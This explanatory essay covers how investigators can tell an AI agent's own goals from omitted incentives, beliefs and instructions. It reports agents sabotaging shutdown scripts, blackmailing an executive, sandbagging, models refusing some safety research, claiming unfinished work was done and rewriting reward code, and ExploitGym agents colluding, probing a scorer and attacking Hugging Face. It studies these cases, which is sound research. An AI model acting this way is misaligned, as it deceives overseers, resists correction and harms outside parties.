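The investigator wants to know *b*, the extra share that the penalty does not explain. Leaving out *z* gives an estimate of *b* + *c* × *d* instead, where *d* is the average of *z* over the agent's choices minus its average over the program's. The value of *c* is 45 − 20 = 25 points. The penalty is a factor in half of the agent's choices and none of the program's, so *d* is 0.5 and the bias is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 points. Subtracting this bias reduces the residual from 15 points to 2.5.

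The remaining 2.5 points amount to ten orders, or about one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

A missing incentive can also hide a preference. Suppose the company also rewards the agent for spreading its orders among suppliers, which would lower the share of orders a neutral agent gives A by 5 percentage points. With both incentives included, the baseline is 27.5% and the residual is 7.5 points, or about three standard errors. An investigator who stopped after finding the penalty would have concluded too early that the agent had no preference for A.

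Matching the total is also weak evidence that the agent responds to the penalty at all. The investigator should check which orders went to A. If 95 of the 140 orders were urgent and 45 were not, the penalty fits well. If 70 were urgent and 70 were not, it fits badly, because the agent gave A 30 more non-urgent orders than the corrected baseline predicts, and the penalty didn't apply to non-urgent orders.

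### The agent's beliefs about its incentives

The late-delivery penalty is part of the agent's present job, so the investigator could find it by reading the scoring software. Other omissions are harder to find because they may not be in the company's files. An agent trained in a simulated firm that fined late deliveries may keep paying for punctuality in a firm that doesn't. An agent may also be wrong about its present job. It might read an old memo about a $100 late-delivery penalty and not know that the company has since abolished it. With the same delivery records as in the earlier $6 example, this agent will pay up to $6 more for a part from A. Under the true scoring rule, it should pay nothing extra, so an investigator who relies on that rule will see a $6 preference for A.

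The baseline therefore has to use the incentives as the agent understands them. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give a formal version of this, adapted from economic theory. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises:

E[*u*(*a*, *y*)], calculated with the agent's belief μ

Here *y* is the consequence of the action, *u* is how much the agent values it, and μ is the agent's belief about which consequences follow from which actions. The formula omits the true process that produces the consequences. That process can influence the choice only through what the agent learns from experience, and experience may not correct a mistaken belief, because the agent's actions determine what it observes. A purchasing agent that always pays for punctuality will see few late deliveries, so it has little chance to discover that they cost nothing.

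Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much such beliefs matter, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. Both copies then took the same test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could not finish the task without it.

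For a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. A baseline built from the test's actual scoring would predict the same rate for both copies, so it can't explain the 78-point gap. The leaders' supposed wishes can't explain it either, because if the model had followed them, the other copy would have broken the promise more often.

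An agent's belief about who is checking its work can affect what it does even if the belief is wrong. OpenAI makes this point about metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task it was given.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much a false belief can affect what we infer about agents' goals. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. An agent proves success by submitting a flag, a piece of data hidden in the software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

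In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it acts or answers. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that those agents made mistakes.

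A natural baseline for this test is an agent that tries to maximise its own score. Such an agent might well cheat, and might trade information with others for its own benefit. But some agents tried to find out something useful to the others by taking part in experiments that could end their own run or make their own task impossible. The baseline does not predict this, because an agent whose run has ended can't use what the others learn.

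The agents acted as they did partly because they were wrong about the scoring. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting the specified weakness. Their instructions said they would fail if they got the flags any other way, and they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts to check. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

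Under a baseline built from the true scoring, the agents would therefore submit the flag and stop. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer or its code, while only 21 had mentioned helping their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra recalls assuming at first that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks.

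The imagined check also changed what the agents thought they had to lose. Many had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it, even if they later solved the task properly. They called this being "poisoned". Suppose a solved task is worth one point. An agent with a 30% chance of solving it gives up 0.3 points on average by ending its run, but an agent that believes it is disqualified expects to give up nothing. Some agents used this argument to recruit others. One recruit with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

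Many of the tasks were also impossible, which left agents with little to lose even before they saw a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness can't be exploited in roughly 30–40% of the tasks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, but the agents on the board had clearly been given the hardest ones.

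An agent that cares only about its own score, and expects to get zero whatever it does, has nothing to lose by helping but also nothing to gain, so it would be indifferent between helping and doing nothing. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* (2026), Cotra said in an interview that agents that had solved their task legitimately also helped the group. They too may have had little left to lose, but their own score gave them no reason to help.

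The risk to their own score mattered to at least some agents. One devised a way to send the others information about the scorer after it submitted its answer. Shortly before submitting, it deleted its version of the experiment, having estimated that the benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own task. Recruiters also looked for agents with little budget left. The agents that made sacrifices were therefore partly selected for having little to lose, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a typical agent would give up.

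### Training to collaborate

One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues noted that this training could explain why agents accepted assignments from one another, but whether it did was outside the scope of their investigation.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trains its models to exchange information through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised their own channels without the tool and training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit spread from tasks where collaboration helped. That would explain why the agents looked for one another, but collaborating on a shared task does not usually require one agent to give up its own result.

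The LessWrong post suggests a kind of training that would reward such sacrifices. Suppose five agents work on separate problems, and each receives a reward equal to the number that the whole group solves. Each has a 20% chance of success, so the expected total is 1. If one agent abandons its own problem and instead runs an experiment that raises the others' chances to 40%, the expected total rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. An agent rewarded only for its own answer would lose 0.2 in expected reward by doing this, but under the shared reward it gains 0.6. Agents trained this way might keep making such sacrifices in a test that scores each of them separately. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to collaborate, but the shared reward is the post's inference.

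A commenter on the post proposes a different omitted incentive. If training rewards agents for doing work assigned by a coordinating agent, they may learn to follow whatever instructions they encounter. An agent's willingness to make sacrifices should then depend on whether another agent asks, and how insistently, whereas if shared rewards are the cause, it should depend on how much the agent thinks the group will gain. The commenter finds evidence for both explanations. Many of the experiments that required sacrifices followed explicit requests from recruiters, but some early ones were the agents' own idea, and those agents wrote that they were doing it for the others.

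Another post, *Liquid intelligence*, points out that most of the agents were copies of the same model, and argues that copies have a strong reason to cooperate because each can expect the others to decide as it does. This might explain an exchange of favours, but it is less convincing for an agent about to end its run, because that agent can no longer receive favours.

A baseline that includes the agents' beliefs about the scorer can explain the main purpose of the attack and much of what the agents seemed to sacrifice. It can't explain why agents with nothing to gain chose to help. Past training could explain that, but it is debatable whether a disposition left over from training counts as an omitted incentive or as the agent's own goal.

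### Trained dispositions and the agent's own goal

One answer is that such a disposition is an omitted incentive, because an investigator who knew the training rewards could have predicted it. Greenblatt argues along these lines in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models since replaced by newer ones. On long tasks that were hard to check, these models often skipped the difficult parts, stopped early and described the work as finished. Greenblatt thinks the cause is "primarily" poor incentives in reinforcement learning, not coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. If graders can't easily see that part of a task is missing, a model may get more reward for leaving it out than for trying it and visibly failing.

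The other answer is that the disposition belongs to the agent. The agent no longer receives the training reward, so that reward is not a current incentive. Almost everything a trained agent does can be traced to its training, so if that origin meant a disposition could not be the agent's own goal, no trained agent could have goals of its own. People also get many of their aims from their upbringing, and we still regard those aims as theirs.

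The second answer fits the definition of an agent's own goal better, because the definition refers to the incentives and instructions of the agent's present role. The first is still useful for choosing a remedy, since a developer who knows which reward produced the disposition can correct it in the next round of training. A firm that only uses the agent can't change how it was trained, and has to expect the same behaviour in other jobs.

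One practical test is to remove the incentive in a way the agent can see and check whether the behaviour persists. If the purchasing agent learns that late deliveries are no longer penalised and stops paying extra for A, it was responding to the penalty. If it keeps paying extra, something in the agent is sustaining the behaviour without the incentive.

Greenblatt's attempts to fix the early stopping come close to this test. The models sometimes said they stopped because of time constraints that did not exist. Explicit instructions to be thorough often failed, and so did a checklist the model had to complete before finishing. The behaviour therefore persisted when the present job gave no reason for it. But Greenblatt could not tell whether the models believed their own excuses. If they did, they may have been responding to a deadline they wrongly thought they had. Greenblatt is also unsure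 how much of the problem would remain if developers corrected the rewards in their current training tasks.

Persistence alone does not establish a goal, because a habit can persist too. In a shorter account of their experiments, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues describe a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, which it may have learned as a fixed trick without any reasoning about rewards. An agent with a goal should change its methods when circumstances change. If the company blocked direct orders to A, an agent that wanted A to have the business might buy A's parts through a reseller, while an agent with a fixed habit would probably fail to place the order. Greenblatt takes a position somewhere between the two, attributing most of the Claude models' behaviour to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in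 training.

Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some of the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in fewer than 1% of cases, and retraining the models not to cheat did not eliminate it. The disposition to rewrite the code therefore survived corrective training, but it might not survive if cheating were no longer rewarded, since rewriting the code would still have raised the model's reward in this experiment. The review also cautions that the series of training tasks was artificial.

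It is hard to convince an agent that an incentive is gone when the agent doubts what it is told. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, another LessWrong post, describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about what the test was really for. The model reasoned through so many layers of what the testers might want it to think that its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. If such a model continues a behaviour after being told that nobody is scoring it, it may not believe what it was told. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs through training rather than just stating the new rule in a prompt.

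In the Hugging Face incident, some agents wrote that helping would do nothing for their own task, and helped anyway. They seem to have acted without expecting a reward, which is some evidence for a disposition to help that doesn't depend on reward. But many had also received requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. A better test would be to run the same agents again without the requests, after convincing them that each would be scored alone. However, Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and says its own researchers can't use it either.

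## Operator instructions and informal norms

Some of the agents that helped attack Hugging Face may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. An evaluator who built the baseline only from the test's own instructions would count that obedience as a deviation. Ordinary operator instructions can cause the same error.

The investigator may not have seen the operator's instructions. Suppose the purchasing agent's system prompt contains a line about choosing supplier A when the offers are close. A was the cheapest on 80 of the 400 orders. If A was within 3% of the cheapest price on another 60, an agent that reads "close" as "within 3%" gives A 140 orders. But an investigator who finds the line still has to guess how the agent reads it. If A was within 1% on 25 further orders and within 5% on 90, the corrected baseline could be anywhere from 105 to 170 orders.

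Instructions can also conflict, and then the baseline needs an order of priority. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its models to put an application developer's instructions ahead of the user's. An agent may not follow the order its developer intended.

An agent may also mistake background text for an instruction. A memo in the files might mention that the company nearly lost supplier A last year. A human buyer would read this as information, while an agent might conclude that its job includes keeping A happy.

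### The shutdown experiments

The dispute about whether AI models resist being switched off can depend on a few sentences of instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems and a command for fetching each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the computer down, so a model that went ahead could not finish the series. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

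Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. When Palisade also told the models to comply even if the task was unfinished, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests. If the baseline is an agent that follows instructions, all this sabotage is a deviation, and it is easy to attribute it to a wish to survive.

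Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
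|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original wording, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

When Gemini did not follow the instruction to allow a shutdown, it wrote in its chain of thought that it had to find a way to complete the task or save its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear to them which took priority. On this account, the error was in the baseline, which was set as if the priority were clear.

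In a later and much larger Palisade study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that clearer instructions did not always prevent models from resisting shutdown. Resistance varied greatly between models and with the strength and clarity of the instruction. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite explicit instructions to leave it alone. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Since developers normally write the system prompt, a baseline that used OpenAI's intended order of priority would have predicted the opposite.

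The two groups' results differ at least partly because of wording. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, kept Palisade's environment and changed only the prompts. With Palisade's wording, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own larger sample. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it never did. The DeepMind researchers had already tested Palisade's clearer prompts in the DeepMind environment and found that they worked less well than their own. Like DeepMind's wording, Palisade's strongest wording gave the shutdown priority over any other instruction, but DeepMind's also told the model to keep running the command, which may have made it clearer how to comply.

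If a model never resists in 100 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.3% if it never resists in 1,000 runs.

### Whether clearer wording removed a motive or outweighed it

Critics of the DeepMind analysis reply that the original instructions were clear enough. Someone who has agreed to hand over their pen during a quiz if asked would not then hide it. On this view, the models had a real tendency to avoid shutdown, and the stronger wording only outweighed it.

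A simple model shows what the experiments can say about this. Let *T* be the pull of the unfinished task, *S* any aversion to shutdown as such, and *I* the pull of the instruction to allow it. The model resists when:

*T* + *S* > *I*

Suppose *I* is 6 under the original wording. A model with *T* = 5 and *S* = 2 resists, as does one with *T* = 7 and *S* = 0. If clearer wording raises *I* to 10, both comply. The critics are therefore right that this change cannot distinguish a model that is averse to shutdown from one whose only goal is to finish its maths.

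The condition where the shutdown came after the task is more informative because *T* is close to zero. Gemini always complied, so *S* must have been weaker than an ordinary request to shut down. That rules out a strong survival drive in this setting but not a mild one, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge.

The threat to wipe and replace the model is a weaker test than it looks. If the threat doubled *S* from 2 to 4, the total would be 9, which is still below 10, and compliance would stay at 100%. Palisade tried a similar threat with weaker instructions, telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. An aversion to shutdown would produce that result, but so might a goal of finishing the task, since a model that never runs again can't finish it. Palisade also thought the models had probably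 recognised the threat as fiction.

The 97% rate shows that *T* + *S* was greater than *I* for at least one model under one explicit instruction. An explicit instruction is therefore not always enough, but the rate does not show how much of the resistance came from *S*.

Some critics think that the size of *S* matters little for safety. Being switched off gets in the way of almost any task, so a capable agent could work out in each new job that it should avoid shutdown, without valuing survival for its own sake. DeepMind researchers reply that the operator's instructions can also override an aim that came from them, so operators could keep control by stating their priorities. An aim that the agent carries from job to job would be much harder to control. The definition of an agent's own goal makes the same distinction. Sabotaging a shutdown to finish assigned maths problems is a serious fault,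 but the aim came from the user, so it does not count as the agent's own.

### A sentence about goals and a document about deployment

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, and it tried to blackmail the executive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that Hopman and colleagues later tested a similar threat. The prompt had asked the model to analyse its situation and what it meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed this request, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

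An investigator who saw the request as harmless background would have attributed all 86% to the model. But the 68-point drop does not rule out a contribution from the model. The request did not mention blackmail, and a model with no disposition to protect its goals or its survival would have had little reason to respond with a threat. The request and such a disposition may have worked together, in which case no split of the 86% between them is correct. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation. The post cites work by Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning in the chain of thought had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which suggests that something else was causing the blackmail.

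Newer models behave better in scenarios of this kind. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models under five sets of instructions, ranging from safety reminders to open permission, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have substantially mitigated the problem in their latest models. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

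The Alignment Forum post also describes a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability. DeepSeek R1 took a maths test in an environment that included a document about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. R1 often took the document as an instruction to underperform, although a low score in that setting looks like an attempt by the model to protect its own future. The post plausibly suggests that R1 read the document this way because almost everything in a model's environment during reinforcement learning is relevant to the task, so the model may assume that a surprising document is an instruction.

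### Ten alarming behaviours

The post lists ten alarming behaviours with benign explanations, including the shutdown, blackmail and sandbagging cases. The other seven are as follows.

| What the model did | Explanation offered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory text about Anthropic in the real ones | It took the planted text for an attack and had learned in training to ignore such attacks |
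| Claude models refused to help with some safety research | They may have taken the requests for attempts to trick them into breaking their rules |
| Claude Mythos Preview finished tasks by aggressive methods that users would not endorse | It was overzealous about the user's goals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in tests of its behaviour | It often saw the tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
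| Gemini models recognised what misbehaviour a test was looking for, and then did it | The post calls this "reverse eval awareness" |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool | The tool was faulty, and the model obeyed once instructions covered that case |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to practice questions into a prompt that it was supposed to improve | Poor judgement, since it stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was doing this |

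The post uses the list to support the general claim that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. The list is good evidence that such explanations are possible and varied, but poor evidence of how common they are, because it contains only cases chosen for having them. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many other cases researchers investigated and what they found.

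Even a random sample of ten incidents would leave a lot of doubt. If all ten proved benign, the share of incidents with a worse cause could still be as high as 26% (at that rate, ten benign cases in a row would occur about 5% of the time). There is also a possible conflict of interest, because in at least five of the ten cases the investigators worked for a company whose model they were investigating. Their employers would prefer a benign answer, though the investigators may still be right, and they had the best access.

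"Benign" also means different things in these cases. When Gemini 3 Pro's tool failed, its instructions didn't cover the situation, and the baseline was wrong because it was built on the assumption that they did. The explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's behavior is excessive zeal, a trait of the model that could reappear in other jobs. An investigator who attributed that behavior to a faulty baseline and looked no further would wrongly clear the model.

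Close investigation does sometimes confirm that a disposition is real. *Model Incrimination* formed hypotheses from the chain of thought, tested them by changing the environment, and concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it is disposed towards less effort. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson considered whether a related model, Kimi K2.5, exposed a company's wrongdoing because it had inferred an instruction to do so from the company's documents. They found that ethical concern was the largest single influence.

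### When an agent exploits an unclear instruction

An agent can understand what the user meant by an ambiguous prompt and still choose the other reading because it suits the agent's purposes. Finding an ambiguity in the prompt therefore does not show that the agent was confused.

In one experiment in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told Llama-3.1-70B to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". The model gave away one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). When the researchers asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered correctly. It therefore understood the ordinary meaning of the request but acted on a narrower one.

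The experimenters had given the model the goal of keeping the objects, so this is not evidence of a goal of its own, but it shows that an ambiguous instruction and a deliberate choice can both help explain the behavior. Another of their experiments suggests a way to detect a deliberate choice. They gave models a tax rule with two possible readings, then swapped the tax rates attached to the two outcomes. A model that always reads the rule the same way will pay the lower rate in one version and the higher rate in the other, while a model that looks for loopholes will change its reading to get the lower rate in both.

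The company could do the same with its instruction about close offers. If the instruction named supplier B instead of A, an agent without favourites should apply the same standard of "close" to B. An agent that accepts a 5% premium when the instruction names A but only 1% when it names B is using the instruction to hide a preference for A.

### Why written incentives miss much of what people do

Companies leave much out of their written rules because they cannot specify it in advance. Economists call the informal agreements that fill the gap relational contracts. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) defines them as collaboration that depends on "the shadow of the future" rather than on courts. Each side keeps its promises because it would be worse off later if it broke them.

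One of their examples is Lincoln Electric, which makes arc welders. It pays workers a fixed rate for each task, plus a bonus that depends on managers' opinions of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Over several decades the average bonus was about as large as the pay for tasks. An economist who predicted the workers' behaviour from the written rates alone would have left out about half of their pay and their reason to help colleagues or suggest improvements.

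At Toyota, assembly-line workers can pull a cord to call a supervisor, and the line may stop if nobody solves the problem. No manual can list every problem that justifies pulling the cord, so workers and supervisors have to develop a shared sense of when to pull it and what happens to someone who pulls it wrongly. Gibbons and Henderson point out that when one party does something unexpected, the other has to work out whether it misunderstood the agreement or is taking advantage. An investigator faces the same question when an AI agent deviates from a baseline.

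Their basic model shows when such an agreement will last. Let *C* be a party's yearly gain from cooperating, *D* its gain in the year it breaks the agreement, and *P* its yearly gain afterwards, when the other side no longer cooperates. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate at which it discounts the future, which is higher if the relationship may end soon. Cooperation pays if:

*r* < (*C* − *P*) / (*D* − *C*)

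Suppose loyalty to A is worth $50,000 a year to the purchasing company, including the value of priority in a shortage. If the company took every cheaper offer this year while A still treated it as a loyal customer, it would gain $70,000 this year, but only $40,000 a year after that, because A would then treat it like any other customer. Loyalty pays if the yearly discount rate *r* is below (50 − 40) / (70 − 50) = 0.5, that is, if the company values next year's dollar at more than about 67 cents. A baseline that compares only this year's prices would show loyalty as an unexplained $20,000 loss.

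*Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) reports that from the 1950s to the early 1990s, American carmakers usually gave suppliers one-year contracts, had as many as six to eight suppliers for a part, and chose mainly on price. Japanese carmakers formed long relationships with suppliers and were much less likely to switch over small price differences. The paper also cites a theoretical model by Simon Board in which the best policy is to buy only from a group of insiders, even when an outsider is more efficient. Compared with a program that always takes the cheapest offer, a buyer following that policy would seem to have favourites for no reason.

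Such customs are hard for outsiders to see, even with full access. General Motors and Toyota ran a factory together from the mid-1980s. One GM manager was ordered to photograph every inch of it and make another plant look the same, but copying its appearance could not reproduce the relationships between the people who worked there. GM took more than two decades to adopt Toyota's practices consistently.

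### How a custom reaches an AI agent

Gibbons and Henderson's model explains why the purchasing staff are loyal to A, but not why the agent would be. If the company scores the agent order by order, the agent gains nothing from A's goodwill next year, so it must have picked up the custom in some other way.

The purchasing agent may have learned from people that a good buyer stands by a supplier who helped in a crisis. It can read the staff's past orders and messages, and its language model was trained on a great deal of text about how people behave at work. There is little direct evidence about how strongly such workplace customs carry over from training text into an agent's decisions, so an investigator should treat this explanation as a hypothesis to test.

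Conventions can also arise among agents themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent could see its own last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. With all four models tested, the whole group still settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds of play across the group.

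Some letters won more often than others, even in groups whose agents had shown no preference at the start. In games with only two letters, the researchers traced this to how agents responded to their history. For example, agents that had failed twice, first with M against Q and then with Q against M, picked M next 85% of the time. After the same failures in the opposite order, they picked Q only 45% of the time. This difference tipped the group towards M. A large enough minority of agents that always used the other letter could also overturn an established convention.

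Something similar could happen in a company where several departments run purchasing agents and save on freight by ordering from the same supplier. The agents might all settle on supplier A when supplier B would have served just as well. An investigator who looked at one agent's orders would see a preference for A that no rule explains. If that preference vanished when the investigator tested the agent alone with an empty memory, that would be evidence for a convention, since a preference of the agent's own should usually persist under those conditions.

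The two routes are hard to separate. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have been repeating what they had read about such games. They showed 14 models the rules and asked what they resembled. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation discards an agent's other options after a match, which makes further matches more likely.

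In response, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that repeating a successful letter explains how a pair agrees but not how a group does. If every pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would stick to different letters. When the researchers asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. They also argue that a memorised script would not explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention, or why some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one convention for another without any such minority.

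These replies make it unlikely that the models were repeating a known result, because no text could have specified which letter to choose. The agents' readiness to coordinate could still have come from training. The difference matters to an investigator predicting where the behaviour will appear next, because a convention about the letter A should stay within the group of agents that formed it, whereas a habit from training text may appear wherever anyone uses the model.

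A general habit of loyalty to suppliers, learned in training, would come close to being a goal of the agent's own, since it would guide the agent's choices across jobs. But the agent would be loyal to whichever supplier had earned it. At a firm that B had helped through a shortage, an agent with this habit would favour B, while an agent that favours A for A's own sake would still favour A.

### Looking for the custom about supplier A

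The company's staff are the obvious people to ask, but they may not think to mention a practice they take for granted. Asking about events, such as when they last passed over a cheaper offer and why, is more useful than asking about policy. The investigator should ask before revealing the agent's orders, because people who know that the agent favoured A may produce a reason for it. The investigator can also ask suppliers. Helper surveyed American car-parts suppliers in 1989 and 1993, asking among other things whether they expected a customer to help them or to switch at once to a cheaper rival. In 1989 GM scored best of the three Detroit carmakers on such questions, but by 1993 suppliers felt they could not trust it. Customs can change within a few years, so the interviews should cover the period whose records the agent has read.

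Records of past human buyers' orders can show how strong the custom is. Suppose the staff gave A 60 of 300 comparable orders (20%) before the shortage and 170 of 500 (34%) afterwards, although A's prices had not changed relative to its rivals'. A baseline that follows the staff's later practice would give A 136 of the agent's 400 orders. The agent gave it 140, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

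This match shows that people in the same job made choices similar to the agent's, possibly for different reasons. The staff may have cared about late deliveries, or the agent may have a preference for A that happens to roughly match the custom. The conditions attached to a custom can help separate these explanations. Toyota, for example, gave less business to suppliers that missed its targets and dropped those that did not improve. If the purchasing staff cut A's share to 22% whenever it delivered faulty parts, and the agent kept it at 35%, the custom does not explain the agent's orders in those periods.

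The company could also test other agents in the same role. If an agent built on a different model also favours A after reading the same records, the cause is probably in the workplace. If it does not, and the original model favours A even at a firm with no history with A, the cause is more likely to be in the model. The agents must not see each other's orders during the comparison, or one agent's preference could become a custom for the rest.

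## Baselines flexible enough to excuse anything

An investigator who looks hard enough for a hidden penalty, an unread instruction or an office custom to explain an agent's behaviour will usually find one. The search is sound as long as it can fail. But if the investigator may add a new incentive, instruction or belief to the baseline every time a residual appears, no behaviour can count against the agent. The investigator will then falsely exonerate an agent with a real fault by blaming the baseline instead.

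### Three assumptions and no residual

Suppose the purchasing agent really favours supplier A. It gave A 140 of 400 orders, while the investigator's program predicted 80. The investigator first assumes that the company penalises late deliveries, and chooses a penalty that raises the prediction to 116. The staff have been loyal to A since the shortage, so the investigator adds a small bonus for A, which raises the prediction to 130. Perhaps the agent also reads the instruction about "close" offers generously. If "close" means, say, within 2%, another ten orders go to A and the residual is zero.

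None of these assumptions is absurd, but each contains a number that the investigator chose to fit the remaining gap. If the agent had given A 180 orders, the investigator could have explained them with a bigger penalty. If it had given A only 40, the investigator could have assumed a rule about spreading orders among suppliers, or a memo about A's faulty parts. Because this method could have explained 40, 140 or 180 orders, it would have predicted none of them.

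This flexibility lowers the probability that the baseline assigns to any one result. A baseline that could have fitted any number of orders from 0 to 400 equally well gave 140 a probability of only 1 in 401, or 0.25%. The staff's own records show that they gave A 34% of comparable orders after the shortage. An agent that copied them would give A exactly 140 of 400 orders about 3.8% of the time. Both the flexible baseline and the copied custom can account for the 140 orders, but the figure supports the copied custom about 15 times as strongly.

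An investigator who ignores this penalty, and treats the patched program as if it had predicted 140 all along, can never find evidence that the agent has a goal of its own. The earlier calculation started with a 2% probability of a goal. If the no-goal explanation always fits the orders as well as a goal would, Bayes' rule leaves that probability at 2%, however many orders the investigator sees.

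### Rival theories and invented risks

Economists have the same trouble with explanations made after the fact. In the 1990s a growing number of studies reported that share prices take years to adjust to events such as mergers, stock splits and new share issues, which would mean the market is inefficient. Fama (1998), in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, replied that most of these anomalies shrank or vanished when researchers used a different model of normal returns or measured them differently. For example, Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler had found that shares with poor returns over three to five years tended to do well afterwards, and attributed this to investor overreaction. In 1996, Fama and French published a model with several risk factors that explains this pattern as compensation for risk.

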